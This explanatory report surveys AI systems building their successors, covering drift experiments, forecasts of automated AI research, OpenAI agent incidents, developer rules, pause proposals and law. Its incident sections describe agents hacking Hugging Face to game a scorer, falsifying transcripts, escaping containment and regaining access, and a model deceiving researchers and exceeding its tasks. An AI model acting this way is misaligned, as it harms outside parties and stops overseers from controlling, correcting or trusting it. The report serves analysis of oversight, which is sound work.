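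Across all tasks combined, openness runs scored higher than control runs, and conservation runs scored lower. If ties are rare, the reported effect sizes mean that a randomly chosen openness run beat a control run about 69 per cent of the time, and a conservation run did so about 37 per cent. The irrelevant text made no clear overall difference, so the length of the instructions probably does not explain the results. However, openness did not help in the number game 2048, and conservation did not hurt when the agent searched for formulas to fit data.

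The agents' final programs also differed on a programming-contest problem that required drawing a polygon around some points but not others, averaging 1,771 lines under openness, 949 without values and 395 under conservation. The agents kept to a method that searched column by column in all ten conservation runs, but switched to a more flexible one in every openness run.

The most interesting result for people's influence over later versions concerns agents that could revise their own values. Liang and colleagues tested this on the contest problem only. The average score for openness fell from 571,927 to 557,242 and the average for conservation rose from 511,544 to 536,851, which narrowed the gap between them by about two-thirds. The value statements usually grew to several times their original length and became much more specific to the task.

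Liang and colleagues see this as a reason for people to keep overseeing the design of values, because the best statement lost some of its advantage. But revision also improved the worst statement, so it narrowed the difference that people had deliberately created. Within fifteen rounds, agents that had started with opposite instructions were performing more alike, although nobody had told them to converge. This resembles value drift in a set of written instructions, but it occurred on a single problem, and the researchers measured performance much more carefully than the content of the revised values.

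Claude Opus 5 stayed the same throughout the experiment. Later rounds inherited code, tools and notes, so a later program could take over an earlier one's style, but the experiment did not show a new model taking over an old one's drives. Openness and conservation were also ways of working that could be entirely compatible with what developers want, unlike a tendency to deceive them.

In the main experiment, the agent reread the original value statement before every round. The programs may have kept their character because of the inherited code, the repeated instruction or both. Removing the statement halfway through a run would show how much of that character the code preserves on its own.

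### Between a stated choice and a trained successor

No published experiment appears to have followed drives through several generations of AI systems in which each system built the next. Vo and colleagues came closest, with ten rounds of real training, but people designed the training and every student started from the same model. The models that Hao and Ho questioned made choices about a successor but did not train any system.

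Choosing continuation from a list of three options is much easier than bringing it about. Someone training a real model makes many small decisions about data, graders and settings, none of which is labelled "continuation". An AI system would have to notice which decisions mattered and keep favouring the same outcome, perhaps while people or other software checked its work. It would also need considerable skill, because a successor trained to call itself the continuation of an older model could still have quite different drives.

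Claude Sonnet 5 has already designed training that reduced unwanted behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, although people specified what to change and how to measure it. Whether a model would use the same skill to preserve its own tendencies is a separate question, and its answers to scenarios are poor evidence. A model might choose to preserve its tendencies in a scenario but follow its developers' instructions in a real project, or it might give the approved answer in the scenario and act differently in the project.

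A direct test could begin with agents that have a harmless preference, such as a liking for a particular animal, and a comparison group without it. Each agent would post-train a successor from the same written description of good behaviour, which would not mention the preference. Each successor would then train the next model, and so on for several generations. An outside team would give every generation the same tests under different prompts, because Vo and colleagues showed that changing the prompt can hide a trait.

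Starting some successors from different pre-trained models would help separate deliberate choices from subliminal learning, which is much weaker between dissimilar models. Having people review the training data and grading rules in half of the lineages would show how much review changes what later generations inherit. The models would have to be capable enough to post-train others, so each generation would cost far more than in the owl experiments.

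## What researchers say in interviews, surveys and forecasts

No experiment has followed AI systems through several generations in which each built the next, so estimates of when that might happen rest partly on expert judgement. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Two earlier interview studies on the subject had eight and five participants.

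### The 25 interviews

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven had written papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops. The other ten came through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics, including five PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofit organisations.

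Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the 25 participants thought automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and that 20 rated it a "severe and urgent" risk. The second figure matches the study, but the first claim is less accurate. All but two participants were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, and the other two disliked the term. In 16 interviews, participants also expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits such as computing power. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

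Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Fifteen participants, optimists and sceptics alike, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models learn what is typical of their training data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell early which ideas are valuable.

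Participants gave several explanations for the split between companies and universities. A former company researcher said that people inside laboratories had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Believers also tend to leave universities for companies, and companies that depend on investors benefit from bold promises. If many people choose their employer partly because of what they already believe, agreement within a company is weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

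### Forecasts with dates

Forecasts about AI systems that automate research or design their successors are narrower than forecasts of general AI, which would have to match people at nearly all mental work. A system could automate AI research and still be poor at legal work or teaching.

In May 2026, Clark estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model would be able to train its successor without human involvement, and 30 per cent for 2027. He expected smaller models to do this first, perhaps within a year or two, because leading models are more expensive and depend on the work of many people.

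Clark argues that most AI progress comes from making a working system larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and that AI systems already do this kind of engineering well. He forecast 2028 rather than 2027 because he thinks research also needs some unconventional ideas, which AI systems have not yet produced in a major way. As evidence against his own view, he notes that no AI system has produced a more impressive flash of insight in the ten years since Move 37, a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. If his forecast has not come true by the end of 2028, he will conclude that today's methods have a fundamental flaw.

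Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Clark's forecast as the chance of a model "fully training its successor", but parts of his essay refer only to a system that could do so. A company might have such a system for years before letting it build a successor alone.

OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but has not said how likely it is to meet it. By its own definition, the company met its previous target of an AI research intern by September 2026. Elon Musk gave the earliest date, saying in March 2026 that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of the year, and no later than 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*

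The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the date by which he sees a 50% chance of such a system from late 2029 to mid-2028.

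The group's dates moved only slightly earlier in August. Its preferred method begins with how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that the gain, defined as the speed-up minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their unaided speed (a gain of 1), that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times (a gain of 19). Growing from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table shows how the date changes if one of his inputs changes.

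| Starting point in August 2026 | Speed-up | Months per doubling of the gain | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 2 times | 5 | May 2028 |
| Faster doubling, based on Anthropic staff surveys | 2 times | 3.5 | November 2027 |
| Larger speed-up, from an Anthropic staff survey | 4 times | 5 | September 2027 |
| Smaller speed-up, from METR's second trial | 1.2 times | 5 | May 2029 |

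The dates in the table are 20 months apart, and METR's trial probably understated the speed-up. The group was encouraged that two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on METR's time horizon, gave similar dates. But the same three people chose the inputs for all the methods, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision to their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo,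 who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given this only a 50 per cent chance before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The definition of a superhuman AI researcher compares AI working alone with people working alone. People working with AI might do better than either, so a company could build such an AI and still keep its researchers. The forecast therefore doesn't predict when people will stop making decisions.

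Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat below half and worries that some people are overreacting.

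### Reasons for doubt

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, rejects the idea that AI will "magically" start generating better and better AI. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he responds to experiments such as Amazon's, in which agents improved a model over four rounds. He says that programs have refined themselves in response to feedback for decades, but that doing the research for a more powerful successor is much harder. He adds that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

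Bentley's conditions describe a system that needs nothing from people. The argument about successors doesn't require that much independence, because people could keep supplying the chips while AI systems did the rest, although progress would then depend on how fast people built data centres. His point about testing is stronger, since faster programming does not shorten a real-world trial. But a company can skip the trial, which would shorten the development cycle and leave people knowing less about the successor's drives when it started work on the next system.

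Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, says in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* that data centres have to divide their capacity among paying customers, training and research, so heavy demand from customers leaves fewer chips for research. Some tasks may also be hard to automate for a while, such as negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. But a CSET report of which Toner was a lead author describes a scenario in which faster progress soon overcomes such bottlenecks.

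John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University who studies ways to control the behaviour of AI models, thinks a modest kind of recursive self-improvement has been happening for years. People use each generation of models to write code for the next. But he says researchers who have tried to get AI models to train new ones have seen minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, illustrates his point. Karpathy had spent months reducing the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours. He then gave the job to an AI agent, which cut the time to one hour and 48 minutes in two days and to one hour and 39 minutes after another five days. The agent's changes included better starting values for the training run. Karpathy had missed these changes in his own work, though he found none of them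 particularly novel.

Thickstun seems right that such improvements involve no creative leap, but an 18 per cent saving on a very able engineer's work also supports Clark's view that leaps may not be necessary. Whether the savings would continue matters more. The agent saved more time in its first two days than in the next five, as one would expect if it found the easiest improvements first.

Other sceptics question the METR study behind November's forecasts. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, reports criticism from people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some objected that Anthropic's redactions made the study insufficiently rigorous, and others that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration, but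 the objection about computing may also apply to experiments.

### The case for alarm

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. He argues that recursive self-improvement speeds up as AI does more of the work, because AI works much faster than people. He believes AI companies are now much closer to the big leaps that earlier experiments failed to produce. He cites Anthropic's charts, which show AI doing a growing share of the research and approaching full autonomy. He finds the likely result "extremely scary" and calls attempting recursive self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

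Anthropic's charts show a steep trend, but none of the work had reached full autonomy by August 2026. Extending the trend to that point assumes that the remaining work will be no harder to hand over to AI. Training runs and a shortage of chips could also limit the speed of development.

Aguirre's argument also depends on fast progress being dangerous, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how it could be. He compares developers to a driver who floors the accelerator with their eyes closed. He imagines AI systems replacing people in making decisions in government and business, or no longer caring about humanity and displacing people to make room for data centres. He also fears that whoever builds such systems first could gain supreme power. A few people might then completely control the systems' drives, leaving everyone else with no say over them.

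### How much these judgements are worth

About 14 per cent of the people Field and colleagues invited agreed to an interview, and those who refused may have been less interested in the subject or less worried about it. The researchers also sought out people who had written about recursive self-improvement. So although 20 of the 25 participants shared the concern, the study doesn't show that 80 per cent of AI researchers do, and Field and colleagues don't claim that it does.

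One author developed the categories for sorting the answers, and Claude classified participants' positions for the charts. Some results depend on how the answers are counted. In the study's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use. In the detailed results, half of the 20 participants who clearly answered a similar question expected companies to keep such systems internal.

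Many of the experts also have a stake in the outcome. Clark co-founded a company that sells AI, and Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the company was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation in its November share sale. Tegmark campaigns for AI safety, and academics have reputations to protect. These interests do not make them wrong, and OpenAI has openly said it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

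Some disagreements are partly about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Anthropic uses the term only in the strict sense, while Ord also includes cases in which AI merely multiplies the speed of progress or the gains soon taper off. Thickstun's example of models that write code for later models could qualify under Ord's definition, while Bentley rejects something much closer to Anthropic's. Thickstun and Bentley may therefore disagree less about current AI systems than their statements suggest.

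Experts have recently tended to underestimate progress. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that the true figure was 1.7 times. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

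The same group had earlier made the opposite mistake. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. They deserve credit for publishing predictions that anyone can check. But a forecast that moves by years in three months is too unstable to rely on for a particular year, and the next large revision could go either way.

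### Questions about influence

Most of these questions and forecasts are about speed or capability. Field and colleagues asked 14 main questions, on subjects such as how AI will accelerate research, whether to expect an intelligence explosion and how to reduce the risks. None was directly about who would decide what later systems pursue. The closest was an optional question about a treaty against AI systems autonomously copying or improving themselves.

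In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. One professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* similarly warns that there will be less and less time for safety checks.

Clark is unusual in quantifying the problem. He calculates that a method for giving systems the right drives that is 99.9 per cent accurate in each generation will be about 95 per cent accurate after 50 generations and about 61 per cent after 500. These figures apply if nobody corrects any of the error, as in the earlier example of drift. At one generation every two months, 50 generations would take more than eight years, so people might have time to correct a small error, provided they could detect it.

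After METR's report, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of power. A forecast about control is hard to check unless the forecaster says which decisions people could no longer make or reverse.

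Ball thinks much of the fear of recursive self-improvement is exaggerated, but he still wants laws to keep people in control of how AI systems develop their successors, "not just in name but in actual fact". Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, expects people to hand over responsibility gradually, so there may never be an obvious "last" human-built model. If she is right, forecasters could learn more by asking about particular choices, such as whether people will still write the instructions for AI graders in 2028.

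## Incidents, pauses and rules for AI-run development

People keep influence over a model in development only if they notice unwanted behaviour and can still stop or correct it. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 tested both abilities. In July, agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models after another agent got online, then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither incident shows an AI system altering its successor's drives, but both occurred while OpenAI was training and testing unreleased models, when people would have to catch such a change.

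### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on sealed environments to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, most of the activity came from a research model trained to be persistent and to work in groups. OpenAI never intended to release this model.

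About 1,200 agents made contact on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

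People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent in training was using a message board and had got online without permission | Did not raise a wider alarm |
| 27 June | An alert led to agents in an ExploitGym run that were exchanging messages | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the shared service that carried the messages | Took the service offline, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
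| 19–20 July | A new alert, followed by evidence of a link to Hugging Face | Stopped the test and blocked it from running again |

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. The alert on 19 July was about activity inside OpenAI's network. Staff linked that activity to the break-in only when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' role a week after the attack had ended, with help from Hugging Face's public statement.

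About eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the decision to stop the test. People could have intervened at any time during those weeks. On 27 June, they knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had planned, and they let the run continue. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the message board. It accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

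Once OpenAI had decided to stop, it acted much faster. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training of the main model and others derived from it, but staff found one more version in use on 29 July. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI said that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

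#### How training strengthened the behaviour

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the model's reasoning from training and found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both become more common as training went on. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original obtained the original and copied it, and the training system rewarded the copy. Training with a grader that people had set up therefore gave the model a tendency that nobody had chosen, and people discovered the trend only in this later review.

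This drift happened within one model's training rather than between generations, but the incident also shows how something could pass between models. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's systems, so they inherited tools rather than drives. OpenAI's decision to stop work on derived models also makes most sense if the company thought those models might share the original's tendencies.

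OpenAI's products have safeguards that were missing from the test. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its coding product cut the rate at which the model attacked systems outside its task by more than 99 per cent. An automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company was therefore protecting its customers' use of AI better than its own research, although internal models have more influence on the next generation.

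Retrospective review works only if the records are accurate. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records. In both accounts, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but a false record could mislead people too.

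Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR and one at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they mentioned any important information it removed. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, so the account of how training strengthened the behaviour comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and a company that releases a model every two months might finish the next one before the investigation ends.

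### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Fortune (2026) reported that after the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer. OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

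On 20 September, an agent in a training run got out of its sealed environment and reached an outside chatbot. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September, but other accounts give the 20th.) OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that training restarted on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

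California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If this is right, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting such behaviour since the spring, and the remaining delay was in stopping the run.

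OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and lets them practise on stored copies of web pages. Before this change, it had used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that offered limited internet access. METR and Redwood Research found several more. People chose what the agents should look for, but the agents did much of the searching.

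Cutting off a model's internet access during training limits what it can do but doesn't change what it tends to do. OpenAI at first treated the July break-in mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company has since understood that the models resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A model can also learn to cheat without internet access, and it would keep the habit when the company later used it to write training code.

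The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was more directly about drives. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that, in internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the model fell short of safety standards. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, mentioning the model's trouble with staying within its authority and "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". The latter may be a polite description of the same deception.

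OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, an ability a model also needs to lead research projects. People found the fault through testing and acted on it before the public could use the model. This is the best evidence in either case that people can still make an effective choice at release. But release comes late in the development cycle, and a company that cancels one can still use the model in its own research or train the next model from it. Outsiders would have no easy way to tell.

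OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1, so it probably either fixed an existing model with more post-training or had already started developing the new one.

#### The case in California

California sued OpenAI over the July incident on 16 November. It alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. No court has tested these claims, and the figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks. In a statement quoted by SDP Noticias in *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA*, OpenAI points to its published investigations, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. NDTV reports that OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

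California wants a court order that would make OpenAI fix the problem, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The court could count violations differently, but the order would probably matter more than the penalties because it could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests its models.

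### Rules that models are supposed to follow

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers cases where Claude helps to develop other models. Claude should shape them only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions behind them, not towards its own views of what training ought to achieve or towards preserving its own traits. Anthropic also asks Claude to keep its work and the resulting models understandable to people, and to show no special leniency when it evaluates its own copies or successors.

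OpenAI took a more general approach in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec. It told models to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions and not to treat self-preservation as a goal in its own right. A model that secretly trained its successor to share its drives would break this rule, which doesn't need to mention successors to cover that case.

Such rules apply to post-training and data selection, where a model may make thousands of small choices that nobody reviews. They are meant to stop a model from deliberately passing its traits to its successors, and they do much less to prevent it from passing on faults unintentionally. A model can follow its instructions and still write flawed training examples because it does not detect the flaws.

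There is little direct evidence that models comply. Claude Sonnet 5 changed an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in the direction people had asked for, but nobody tested whether it also favoured its own traits. The untrained models in Hao and Ho's experiment nearly always chose a successor that would follow the operator, but only in answers to a made-up scenario. The July incident is a reason not to rely on such answers, because hundreds of agents recognised that an action was wrong and took it anyway, after training that had rewarded similar behaviour.

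Developers also teach these rules through training, which is the process the rules are meant to protect. A model that learned its constitution badly might apply the clause on successors badly too. People therefore need a way to check the data and graders a model produces without relying on the model's own account of them.

### An option to slow down or pause

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for an option to slow or pause AI development. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had said that pacing development would make sense, according to Bloomberg. A pause would restore human choice mainly when a company decides whether to begin or continue a training run. It would also give staff time to finish reviewing the current model before they use it to build another.

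The main objection is that a company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to a competitor that continues. OpenAI's two pauses show that a company can stop alone for a short time. In August, OpenAI said its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Yet it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and claimed the model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work. A year-long pause would be much harder for one company to survive, so longer pauses would need an agreement among companies or governments.

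An agreement would also require each side to confirm that the others had stopped. Data centres are hard to hide, but the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. An inspector would have to find out what the chips were doing without learning trade secrets. Short pauses at a single company don't require such checks between parties, but the public then has to take the company's word for what it paused.

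A pause also gains little if the company uses it only to improve containment, since drift shrinks only when people find and correct faults.

### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures to help people see whether they are losing influence. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The paper distinguishes the oversight people achieve from their capacity for it, meaning their expertise, time and tools. This distinction fits the events of 27 June, when OpenAI had a working alarm and staff who traced it to the right agents, but did not use this capacity to stop the run.

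Automation could widen the gap by giving people more work to check, but it could also narrow it because agents record their work in far more detail than people do.

Some of the easiest measures for companies to start tracking are how often AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and what permissions the systems have. Counting attempts by AI systems to subvert their developers would take more effort, and rechecking past work to count the errors that review missed would take the most. Each measure is more informative when combined with others. For example, it would be worrying if AI systems took part in more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in the systems' work.

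The measure on high-stakes decisions bears most directly on human influence. A company could report who decided what to reward in post-training, who approved the training run and who authorised internal use. The measures can show which decisions people have handed over to AI systems, although they cannot return those decisions to people.

Companies may object that such figures, especially those on computing and spending, would help competitors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest sharing some of them only with auditors or governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect secrets but could hide one careless company among several careful ones. A company could also count a decision as made by a human because somebody clicked "approve", unless outsiders can inspect the underlying records.

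### Three priorities for governments

In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues say governments should obtain more information about automated AI research, develop ways to steer and limit it, and prepare society for its effects. They argue that governments must prepare in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking.

On information, they suggest requiring companies to report incidents involving AI research systems and explain how they decide to widen the systems' internal use. Governments could go further and require independent evaluation before internal use. They could also place outside experts inside companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. Both measures would restore a human check at internal release. Deciding which companies to cover is difficult, because a low threshold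 would burden small developers that pose little risk, while a high one could miss a company whose models had become very good at AI research without outsiders noticing.

Their proposals for limiting development are stronger. Governments could allow development to continue only if monitoring is adequate, or cap how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular research workloads. These measures affect whether training is approved and whether it continues. A cap would also make review easier because each generation would differ less from the last.

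Governments could abuse such powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed scheme might let a government slow every company except one it favours. That company's leaders and the government would then decide the drives of the most capable systems, so most people could lose influence even though humans were still in control. Delay would also make people wait longer for better medicines and other advances.

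Preparing society through emergency plans and better defences against misuse helps people cope with AI systems that already exist, but it would not restore any of the choices people lose during development. Faster public institutions could still shorten the time between the discovery of a dangerous fault and a legal response to it.

### The law on models used only inside a company

Existing laws focus on models that companies offer to others. Under the European Union's AI Act, most duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before then. A model that a company uses purely for internal processes can therefore fall outside those duties. The recitals, which guide how courts read the Act, limit this exception to processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. Building the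 next commercial model could count as essential, but that reading is uncertain.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals with internal use more directly. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but with a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

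SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths, serious injuries or very large financial losses from a single incident. Small changes in AI systems' drives from one generation to the next would not obviously meet that definition until they caused a disaster. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't cover internal AI research adequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. California's suit against OpenAI relies on much older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition.

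The state laws can make a company explain its choices about internal use, but the company still makes those choices and writes most of the explanation. A stricter law could require an independent review before internal release. Companies would object to the delay, and the regulator would need staff who can judge the models, when many people with that expertise work for the companies it would regulate.
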